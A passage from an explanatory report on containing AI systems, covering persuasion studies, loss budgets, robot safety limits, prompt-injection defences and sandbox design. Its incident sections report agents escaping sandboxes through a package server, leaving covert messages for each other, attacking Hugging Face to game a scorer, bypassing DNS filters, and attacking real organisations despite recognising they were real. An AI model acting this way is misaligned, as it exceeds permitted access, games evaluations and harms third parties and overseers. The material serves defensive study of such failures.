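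In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters had researched the issues for about eight hours and could win cash prizes.

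In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI had no payment tool. Participants gave the money themselves because of what they had read, so a cap on the AI's payments would not have counted any of it.

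The researchers tested something close to an output limit by making the AI write messages of about 55 words with a delay of about 92 seconds, instead of its normal 294 words in under a second. Its 4.1-point lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. But those debaters still moved opinions by 9.7 points compared with the control, so the slowed AI remained about as persuasive as a very good human. Limiting the number of conversations would restrict how many people the AI reaches, but there is no agreed monetary value for a changed opinion.

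Misleading messages are also hard to detect. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, so a company that relies on complaints to find such messages would miss most of them.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new gift. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary customer reading an email from a shop. The results are good evidence that text alone can change what people believe and do, but weaker evidence of how much harm it would cause.

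For effects like these, the shop can cap something it can count, such as records read, recipients or messages, and have a person review the most sensitive cases. It should leave the loss column blank rather than enter zero, because a zero would be counted in the total as if the effect caused no loss.

### Fixed limits and priced actions

A fixed limit treats every refund below $20 alike, whether it goes to a regular customer or to an account opened that morning. Chen proposes assessing the possible loss from each action. Before an action takes effect, separate software estimates how much more loss it could cause than its safe substitute, then adds a margin for error to get a total called the reserve. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise, the software uses the substitute or asks a person. The full reserve stays deducted even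 if the action causes no loss.

This gives a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the chance that action s loses more than its reserve is at most αₛ, and the αₛ add up to no more than α. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, total losses never exceed total reserves, which cannot exceed the starting budget. With α at 5%, the guarantee may fail up to one time in twenty, and it does not limit how large the loss would then be.

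Chen compared the two approaches in a simulated refund service with five scenarios. The simulation counted wrongly refusing honest customers as a loss, because otherwise blocking everything would have looked best. Without limits, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap on each action released about 75% of the agent's authority, weighted by the type and size of action, and lost an average of $287. The priced system with a budget of 700 units released 77% and lost $147. With a budget of 1,000 units, it allowed everything and lost the same $302 as with no limits.

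The result favours pricing, but the fixed cap was a weak alternative. It applied to each action separately and, unlike the shop's float, did not limit the cumulative total. Chen also wrote the loss model, and there were only five scenarios.

Another test shows why the total matters under either approach. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons, each within the cap for small payments, gave away the same $500 with no reserve at all. The remedy is to price cumulative exposure E by a formula such as

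Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(E − 50, 0),

and charge each action for the increase in Φ that it causes. The first coupon is then free and the other nine need 75 units each, which again makes 675. Chen proves that the total stays the same however the agent divides the payments, provided that all of them count towards the same total. Seven coupons would still fit within a budget of 500, so the software also prices the whole set before it releases the first. Fraudsters who spread their claims over several customer accounts could still escape if the shop keeps a separate total for each.

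Pricing also works poorly for catastrophic actions. Chen replayed 360 recorded attempts at database tasks under different budgets. Up to a budget of 6,250 units, the system allowed no destructive commands. At 6,500, just above the reserve for deleting a table, 53.3% of the replays included a destructive command, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. Pricing permits a catastrophic action whenever the budget covers its reserve, whereas a ban on deletion would have held at any budget.

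Prices are also only as accurate as the estimates they are based on. Trout and colleagues argue that past claims will be out of date for agents whose abilities change every few months, and recommend testing the current system instead. Chen points out that an agent that adapts to the prices can invalidate the usual statistical methods for setting them. Insurance also shifts who bears a loss without preventing it. A policy might reimburse the shop for a leaked address, but the customer's address would still be public.

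The two approaches can work together. Prices can decide among ordinary actions within a fixed total, while an outright ban covers the few actions the shop could not survive. Chen's system has one such fixed limit. The contract sets the amount above which a payment counts as large, and a bigger budget does not raise that amount.

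## Restricting tools and actuators

A ban on deletions or a cap on refunds is an actuator constraint applied to software. Engineers have restricted the motors and valves of machines in this way for much longer, partly because a robot arm can injure someone before anybody can press the stop button.

### Force and speed limits for robots

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporated the guidance in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. In one approach from that guidance, the robot tracks its distance from people and slows down or stops as they come closer. Another approach allows contact as long as force and pressure stay below a limit for each part of the body.

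ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of contact that traps a body part to 65 newtons (N) for the face and 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, for the chest, hands and fingers. For a brief impact from which the person can recoil, the chest and hand limits double to 280 N, but the specification allows no such increase for the face.

By the time a robot measures the force of an impact, the impact has happened, so designers convert the force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring and ask how fast the robot can be moving if the spring is to absorb the energy without exceeding the limit. The answer is

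v = F / √(μk),

where v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. The reduced mass μ combines the mass of the person and the mass of the robot: 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂. The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and a mass of 40 kg. If the robot's moving parts and load behave like a 10 kg mass, μ is 8 kg and the robot can move at about 0.63 m/s. With a load that brings the robot's figure to 40 kg, the limit falls to about 0.40 m/s.

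These limits apply regardless of which software plans the movements. They offer little protection when the robot is holding a knife, which can do serious harm even at a low force. Designers therefore have to assess the whole application, including the gripper and the workpiece, not just the arm.

### Control barrier functions

A robot that slows down as people approach needs a rule for how fast it may move at each distance. A control barrier function supplies one. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The controller may only choose commands for which

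dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant that the designer picks. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

Suppose a robot moves in a straight line towards a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so with α = 1 per second the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may approach at 1.5 m/s when it is 2 m away, but 0.2 m/s when it is 0.7 m away. A robot that starts at 2 m and always moves as fast as the rule permits will be 1.05 m from the person after one second and about 0.57 m away after three, and will never quite reach 0.5 m.

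A safety filter can apply this rule to any policy, including a trained network that nobody understands. If the policy outputs a command of 0.1 m/s at a distance of 0.7 m, the filter passes it unchanged. If the policy outputs 1 m/s at the same distance, the filter sends 0.2 m/s, the closest command the rule permits.

The guarantee depends on the robot being able to follow the rule. From 2 m, the robot in the example must be able to brake at 1.5 m/s². If the person walks towards it at 1 m/s, the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.5 − 1, and at 0.7 m the robot has to back away at 0.8 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, no available command satisfies the rule. Designers therefore also have to show that the robot will always be able to carry out at least one permitted command.

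### A trusted controller in reserve

Runtime assurance is a broader version of the same idea. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. If a monitor predicts that the controller's commands would take the machine out of its safe region, a simple, well-tested controller takes over. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller.

The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the pilot is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control. The complex controller in this case is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

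Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Pilots would have become annoyed and switched off a system that interfered with ordinary low flying. It therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene, which limits pilots very little but leaves little margin for error in the map or in the aircraft's estimate of its own position.

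In December 2022, learned controllers flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified for testing, for more than 17 hours. By September 2023 the programme, run with the US defence research agency DARPA, had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within about 2,000 feet of it.

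The learned controllers had to stay within the aircraft's flight limits and follow the training rules that human pilots follow in mock combat. Safety pilots sat on board and could take control at any time. When the Air Force and DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, they reported that the safety pilots had not needed to take over, but gave no figure for how often automatic limits had corrected the controllers. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether the controllers flew safely by themselves or because the limits corrected them. The controllers had also learned in simulation. Learning while a filter corrects the controller's actions raises separate problems.

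### Rules on tool calls

The software counterpart of a force limit is a rule about which tool calls an agent may make. An allowlist names the permitted tools. A limit on arguments restricts what the agent can ask a tool to do, as the shop's £50 refund cap does. A read-only credential is a login that lets the agent read data but not change it. The database enforces this restriction itself, so it still works if an earlier check misses something.

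That second layer matters because the two checkpoints have access to different information. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) points out that a check on a proposed call is based on the name the agent gives for a file, while the operating system determines which file that name actually leads to. But the check on the call can inspect the contents of an outgoing message, whereas a control on the network connection may have access only to its destination.

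Fixed rules work poorly for agents that do many different jobs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email tool, which an agent needs to send Alice an update but not to summarize unread messages. In the second case the tool is dangerous because one of the messages may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has written so that the agent will treat it as an instruction. A fixed list of allowed tools must either leave the email tool available during every job or prevent the agent from doing jobs that need it.

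Progent therefore writes a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and produces rules about tool names and arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the rules. For example, if the agent discovers that the user's handle on the messaging service Slack is "alice", the model can narrow the Slack rule to allow messages only to alice.

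The model that writes the rules may itself fall for a prompt injection, so Progent does not trust it to widen them. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can shrink but never grow.

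Shi and colleagues tested Progent on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 70 tools and 97 user tasks in settings such as banking, travel and office work. It measures whether an agent finishes its task and whether planted instructions divert it. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers automatically approved every change that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes widened the rules, so a real user would face few requests for approval.

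Singh and Srinivasa report that in Progent's revised evaluation, restricting the agent's tools reduced the share of harmless tasks completed only slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, the share rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, because diverted agents often fail at their original task. The comparison under attack is less reliable than it looks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's planted instructions overwrite information the task needs, such as the contents of a bill the agent has to pay, which makes the task impossible under any defence.

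The loss of utility also depends heavily on the test. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a competing design, reports Progent's utility as 93.7% on one set of tasks and 69.2% on another, and attributes the lower figure to a structural weakness of allowlists. Competitors have a reason to choose tests on which a rival does badly, but the gap between the two sets suggests that a company can't predict from a single benchmark result how much utility it would lose by using Progent for its own work.

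### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Progent lets the agent read an attacker's text and then checks the tool calls that follow. CaMeL, a 2025 design, stops that text from choosing the calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the paper, also helped design CaMeL.

It uses two language models. The first receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the data the tools return, and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second processes that data, for instance to summarise an email, but has no tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so a rule can forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

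A customer's complaint could then affect the refund agent's summary of it and which of the program's existing branches runs, but it could not add a payment to the program.

This design's weakness is that the first model has to plan before it knows what the data contains. If an email mentions a second invoice, an ordinary agent can look it up, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already covers that case. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failures on harmless tasks to this kind of early commitment.

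*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) addresses another gap, between approving a request and carrying it out. The agent proposes a complete request, such as an email with its recipient and attachment, and trusted software ties the approval to exactly that request. Only a separate program can send anything, and it checks the approval first. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the program refuses to send the email. The agent also works with short summaries and reference numbers in place of most sensitive data. With these controls, the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 31.5% to 0.6%.

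The table shows the share of harmless tasks that agents completed with and without each design. MultiAgentDojo is a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialised agents, each running CaMeL.

| Design | Model and test | Without it | With it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 79.4% | 76.3% | Singh and Srinivasa |
| CaMeL | Original evaluation, AgentDojo | 84% | 77% | Singh and Srinivasa |
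| CaMeL | GPT-5.5, MultiAgentDojo | 86.6% | 73.2% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultiAgentDojo | 76.3% | 42.3% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1, MultiAgentDojo | 78.4% | 38.1% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| SecureClaw | GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 70.1% | 60.8% | Ma and Schmid |

The rows use different models and set-ups, so we can't use them to rank the designs. The share of completed tasks lost with CaMeL varies widely by model. GPT-4.1 lost about half and GPT-5.5 about a sixth. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance work, GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4 percentage points, while Claude Fable 5, equally capable on those tasks, lost 21.4. Stronger models seem to write better plans in advance, but the pattern is too irregular to predict how much the next model will lose.

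The benefit also varies. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo on its own, so adding CaMeL lowered its score by 13.4 points without preventing any further attacks on this benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since determined attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model. A company that uses CaMeL with such a model accepts the lower performance in exchange for protection against attacks that the benchmark does not contain.

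The design also requires more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, input rose from 1.8 million to 2.95 million tokens, and output rose from about 13,000 to 456,000. The defended agents could make up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

### Typed action contracts

A typed action contract moves the limit into the application. Developers define each action an agent may request, including its inputs, the permission it requires, the checks on those inputs and the code that carries it out. To add a client to a company's records, for example, an agent has to fill in the fields of the "create client" contract. The application then runs the same code as when an employee adds a client by hand, so any rule that applies to employees also applies to the agent.

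*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* tested contracts of this kind in working business software. The agent completed 23 of 25 tasks with limits and 17 without them. It made no unsafe changes with the limits, but twice changed the wrong client's records without them. In one scenario, a user asked to update John's phone number when the database contained three clients named John. With the limits, the software returned all three names and prompted the user to choose, whereas without them the model picked one and reported success.

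The application's own security checks could not catch this mistake because the user had permission to edit clients, the records belonged to the right part of the company and the request was complete. Those checks did catch every attempt to exceed the user's permissions, even with the new limits switched off, so part of the safety came from ordinary good practice that the application already followed.

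The comparison has several weaknesses. The system's designers, who have an interest in its success, wrote the scenarios and judged the results. They ran each scenario once per condition, in one application and with one model, GPT-4o mini. They included more awkward cases than an ordinary working day would bring, which favours a system built to handle them. A person also stepped in during eight of the 25 trials with limits, to approve a plan or choose between clients, but in none of the trials without limits, so some of the six additional completed tasks may reflect human help.

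Even so, the result is useful evidence about one failure, choosing the wrong record, because the mechanism is clear. The study also found that a badly written contract can obstruct legitimate work. One contract lacked default values for some fields, and the agent failed validation five times in a row until the developers corrected the contract.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Checking each action by itself can miss a harmful combination, as with the ten $50 coupons. The shop's refund agent could also leak one customer's address to another, using only its permissions to read records and send emails.

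Singh and Srinivasa studied a similar case with a coding agent that had to send a status report to an approved service. An attacker's hidden instruction told the agent to include a secret. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked the legitimate reports, and the agent finished only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. The researchers then let a trusted program outside the sandbox send any request that the tool-call check had approved. This let both the reports and the secrets through, because the check covered only a message's destination, not its contents.

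They next added a check on the contents. All the harmless tasks worked again, but in the larger set two attacks still leaked a secret in a form the check did not detect. A stricter rule, which accepted only reports in an exact agreed format, stopped the attacks but also rejected harmless reports with trivial formatting differences. A more tolerant version stopped the attacks and accepted the harmless reports, but in only four test runs. Singh and Srinivasa, who work for the company Suprep AI Labs, used a single model running on their own machine. They present the results as a counterexample to the idea that approving a destination is enough, and such a small study can support no more than that.

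Agents that are secure individually can also be insecure as a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. An attacker had planted text in the database, which did not divert the first two agents. But the coordinator copied some of the text into its instructions to the third agent, which treated those instructions as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

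Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and an interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. Across the five models they tested, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with separate channels. Separating the channels also reduced the number of tasks some models completed. GPT-4.1's task completion rate fell further, from 38.1% to 24.7%, while the attack success rate fell from 0.5% to zero.

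### Wrong beliefs about the world

A limit on a machine's movements is only as good as the machine's estimate of where things are. If the robot that has to stay 0.5 m from a person has a sensor that reads 0.3 m too far, it measures 1 m when the person is 0.7 m away. The safety filter then allows 0.5 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. Although the filter applies its rule correctly throughout, the robot keeps approaching until the true distance is close to 0.2 m.

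Designers can add the largest likely error to the required distance, so that the robot aims to stay 0.8 m away. That restores the guarantee for errors up to 0.3 m, but the robot can no longer do work that requires it to come closer. Delays in measurement also add error. At 1.5 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds another 0.3 m.

Some physical properties are harder to measure than distance. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, note that a camera can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. In their example of a robot washing a cup, the gripper closes but does not secure the cup, perhaps because the robot's estimate of the cup's position is out of date, the grip is unsuitable, or the movement came too late. A force limit would keep the gripper from squeezing too hard, but it would not detect any of these faults.

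The case of the three Johns is the same problem in software, since the agent's request was valid but it was wrong about which client the user meant. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a related mistake among cooperating agents. When one agent could not find data for the machine or dates the user had asked about, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The coordinating agent, whose plan was already fixed, carried on as if the data were correct. A person who sees the actual record before approving a change can catch some of these errors, as the confirmation steps in the bounded-autonomy study did.

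### Permissions wider than the task

An agent with broad permissions tends to use them, even when nobody is attacking it. The position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites a study in which agents kept to the minimum authority needed, from start to finish, for fewer than 15% of requests. When the agents erred, they nearly always used too much authority and rarely declined to act. Li and Zhao attribute this to how tools are built. Broad tools are easier to call because a narrow tool usually requires details, such as which folder to search, while a tool that searches the whole account may require none.

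They conclude that permission limits have to sit outside the model, because whether an action is safe depends on what authority the user granted, and they argue that the text the model reads does not contain that information. They also cite a case in which training a model against attacks made it more vulnerable to a different kind of attack. An injected request to delete a user's account, presented as part of a routine test, did not resemble the attacks used in training. The original model refused it, while the trained one obeyed 78% of such requests.

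The conclusion holds where a guarantee is needed, since a model can ignore permissions it has read. But the claim that the information is missing is too strong, because a user's request often implies what the agent may do, and Progent's model-written policies depend on that. The harder problem, which Li and Zhao acknowledge, is stating the right permissions for an open-ended task such as "deal with my inbox".

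Narrower permissions would help with overreach, but they do less against an attack that resembles the task. *Bounded Agents* limited its agents by type of action, which reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it examined attacks on a compromised model, it attributed 14 cases, or 78% of those it classified, to attacks that needed the same type of action as the user's task. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill must be able to make payments, so limiting it by type of action would not block a payment to an attacker. A list of approved payees might. If the shop or the user cannot draw up such a list in advance, the attacker can take as much as the cap on the amount allows.

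## Isolating the system in a sandbox

A limit on tool calls works best when developers can list the useful calls in advance. They can't do this for a coding agent, whose main tool runs whatever program the agent has just written. Suppose the online shop asks one to fix bugs in its website. The agent could write a program that tests the shopping basket or one that copies the customer database to a stranger's server, and the tool call would look much the same either way. The shop can instead run the agent's programs in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach.

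### The machine boundary

The shop first has to decide how much of a computer the agent's programs will share with other software. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every program's access to memory, files and devices.

| Boundary | What it does | What can defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The operating system checks each file or connection the program requests against a set of rules | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel | Almost no delay, but good rules are hard to write |
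| Container | The program has its own view of files, network and other programs, but shares the kernel | A flaw in the kernel or the container software, or excessive permissions | Little memory, quick to start |
| Virtual machine | Software called a hypervisor imitates a whole computer, which has its own kernel | A flaw in the hypervisor | More memory and usually a slower start |
| Separate hardware | The program has a physical computer to itself | Any network link, removable disk or person that connects it to other machines | Buying machines, and wiping them between jobs |

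Moving from a container to a virtual machine matters most when the agent is good at finding software flaws. A kernel offers programs hundreds of operations, and a flaw in any of them may give a program in a container control of the whole machine. A program that takes over a virtual machine's kernel controls only that virtual machine. To control the real machine, it still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, which offers far fewer operations to attack. In a 2026 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, leading models escaped from containers in which the researchers had planted weaknesses.

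Separate hardware also closes most of Lampson's covert channels, which depend on a shared machine.

### Files, network and credentials

Even separate hardware gives little protection if the shop puts sensitive data on it that the agent doesn't need. The bug-fixing agent needs a copy of the website's code, but not the payroll or the real customer database. Some bugs appear only with real data, though, so staff have to prepare realistic test records.

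Files can also carry effects out of the sandbox later. If the agent changes a script and an employee then runs it on an ordinary laptop, the script has the employee's permissions. Somebody has to review the agent's changes before they leave the sandbox, or run them first in another restricted environment.

Cutting the network connection stops the agent from sending data out and outsiders from sending it instructions. It also stops the agent from reading online documentation and downloading packages, the ready-made software that most programs depend on.

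Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need their own limit because many work from anywhere. If a key to the shop's cloud storage leaks, the sandbox around the agent no longer protects the storage. The safest arrangement is to keep the key outside the sandbox, where a trusted program adds it to approved requests, so the agent can use the service but can't copy the key. Anthropic does this for code-hosting credentials in the web version of Claude Code, its coding agent.

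If the agent must hold a key, the shop can issue a separate, short-lived one for each job. This is more work to manage than giving every agent the same key, but a shared key makes it hard to tell which agent did what, and staff can't revoke it for one agent without cutting off the others.

### Reach through permitted services

Suppose the shop lets its coding agent contact only one internal server, which keeps copies of public packages. When someone requests a package the server doesn't have, the server fetches it from the internet. If the agent can make the server fetch something else, or take control of the server, the agent can reach the internet too.

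A diagram with an arrow from A to B whenever A can send requests to B shows how far a sandbox reaches. The intended reach is everything one arrow away from the sandbox. The worst-case reach is everything connected to the sandbox by a chain of arrows, since each service along the chain may have a flaw that lets the previous one control it. The shop's chain runs from the sandbox to the package server to the internet, so the worst-case reach is the entire internet, even though no rule allows the agent to connect to it directly.

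A permitted service can also connect sandboxes to each other. If 1,200 agents can all read and write data on a shared server, any of the 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs can exchange messages without a direct connection.

Under Lampson's second rule, the server must be either trusted or confined itself. A package server with internet access isn't confined, so the shop has to trust that it has no flaw a capable model could find. The shop could instead confine the server by removing its internet connection, having staff copy approved packages onto it, and giving agents read-only access. But the agents then couldn't install a package that nobody foresaw they would need.

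### Allowlist or complete disconnection

A network allowlist permits connections to named destinations and blocks the rest. This keeps the agent useful, but the protection depends on every destination on the list. Many useful sites accept uploads, so an agent that can reach a public code-hosting site may be able to publish the customer database there. Singh and Srinivasa's coding agent leaked secrets in much the same way, in reports to an approved service.

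Complete disconnection avoids these problems, but staff have to load everything the job needs beforehand, and they will sometimes miss something. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident describes two such cases from training runs in May. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files, and another needed a protein database, but neither could download them. The first agent tried to reach the internet through an internal package server. The second left a note on that server asking any agent that had the database to upload it.

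OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks. The cases show that a badly prepared task can lead an agent to test the boundary of its sandbox, so a disconnected agent needs an acceptable way to report that it can't finish. They don't show that the agents should have had internet access.

As a compromise, the agent can read a stored copy of the web without sending anything to the original sites, although the copy will be incomplete and out of date.

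### Defaults in coding agents

OpenAI's documentation for its Codex agent, as of late 2025, described an agent that was nearly disconnected by default. On a user's own computer, the operating system let the agent change files only in the project folder and blocked its network access, and the agent had to ask before exceeding these limits. In the cloud version, a set-up stage with internet access installed packages, and the agent then worked offline. Any secret keys supplied for the set-up were removed before the agent started.

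Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and edits. In October 2025 Anthropic added an optional sandbox, in which commands could write only to the project folder. Their network traffic had to pass through a program outside the sandbox that allowed connections only to approved sites. Anthropic reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Fewer prompts may make people safer as well as faster, because someone who approves dozens of harmless requests is likely to stop reading them. But the 84% figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or how much work the agents completed. A strict sandbox can reduce completed work, as it did in Singh and Srinivasa's small study, where the task required sending a report outside.

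Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines tool calls that need wider permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. In preliminary experiments on records of the July incident, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The mode can spare users some decisions, but the boundary then depends partly on a model's judgement again.

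### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had its own container, with no direct internet access and no authorised way to communicate with other agents. The agents could install packages through Artifactory, an internal server that had internet access for that purpose. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests.

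Agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, the service they were permitted to use. They also used the server to leave each other messages. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package server.

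The agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained some of its credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

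Impossible tasks again contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

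OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the package server had crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

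Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. An alert exposed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI linked the two the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) criticises the company for missing warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have prompted an earlier response. In the worst-case bound, the escape raised L, the largest loss from one action, and eleven days without a stop greatly increased N, the number of actions.

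Some limits held. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Agents took over a customer's container on Modal, a cloud platform, but OpenAI and Modal say the agents did not compromise the platform itself. However, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI on 19 July.

OpenAI then removed the package server from this research environment and began requiring virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. A second layer of controls adds little protection if both layers allow access to the same vulnerable server, so removing the server matters as much as adding the controls.

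Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out a similar attack earlier in the year, hijacking a German wiki, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

### The gap in DNS filtering

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past its network limits, this time during a training run. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's report. OpenAI had intended the agent to use only an offline copy of the web.

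When its searches failed, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot, but a web filter blocked the request. OpenAI had left a gap in its filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent used that gap to reach the chatbot and, after a successful test question, sent it 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to get wider access to the web. The known effects were minor compared with July's, but the agent had a working connection to the outside and was trying to expand it.

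Monitoring raised an alert, and a person acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failure of the kill switch. OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and paused other work with its most capable models while it checked the fix.

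The episode shows how hard it is to disconnect a sandbox completely, since it came two months after an incident that had led OpenAI to tighten its network controls. A disconnected sandbox has to block background services such as name look-ups as well as ordinary web traffic.

### Test environments left open

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic looked for similar problems in 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

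The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a simulated network, and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so no model had to break through a barrier to get out.

In the first incident, a fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

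In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that everything around it was simulated.

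In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. The two affected organisations it was able to reach had not noticed anything. Separate infrastructure protected Anthropic's own sensitive systems and customer data, and the registry's automatic security system removed the malicious package.

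Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even such a low rate is a concern when the events are harmful and an organisation runs so many tests. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models away from real targets. That may be right, but instructions can't replace checking that the connection is closed.

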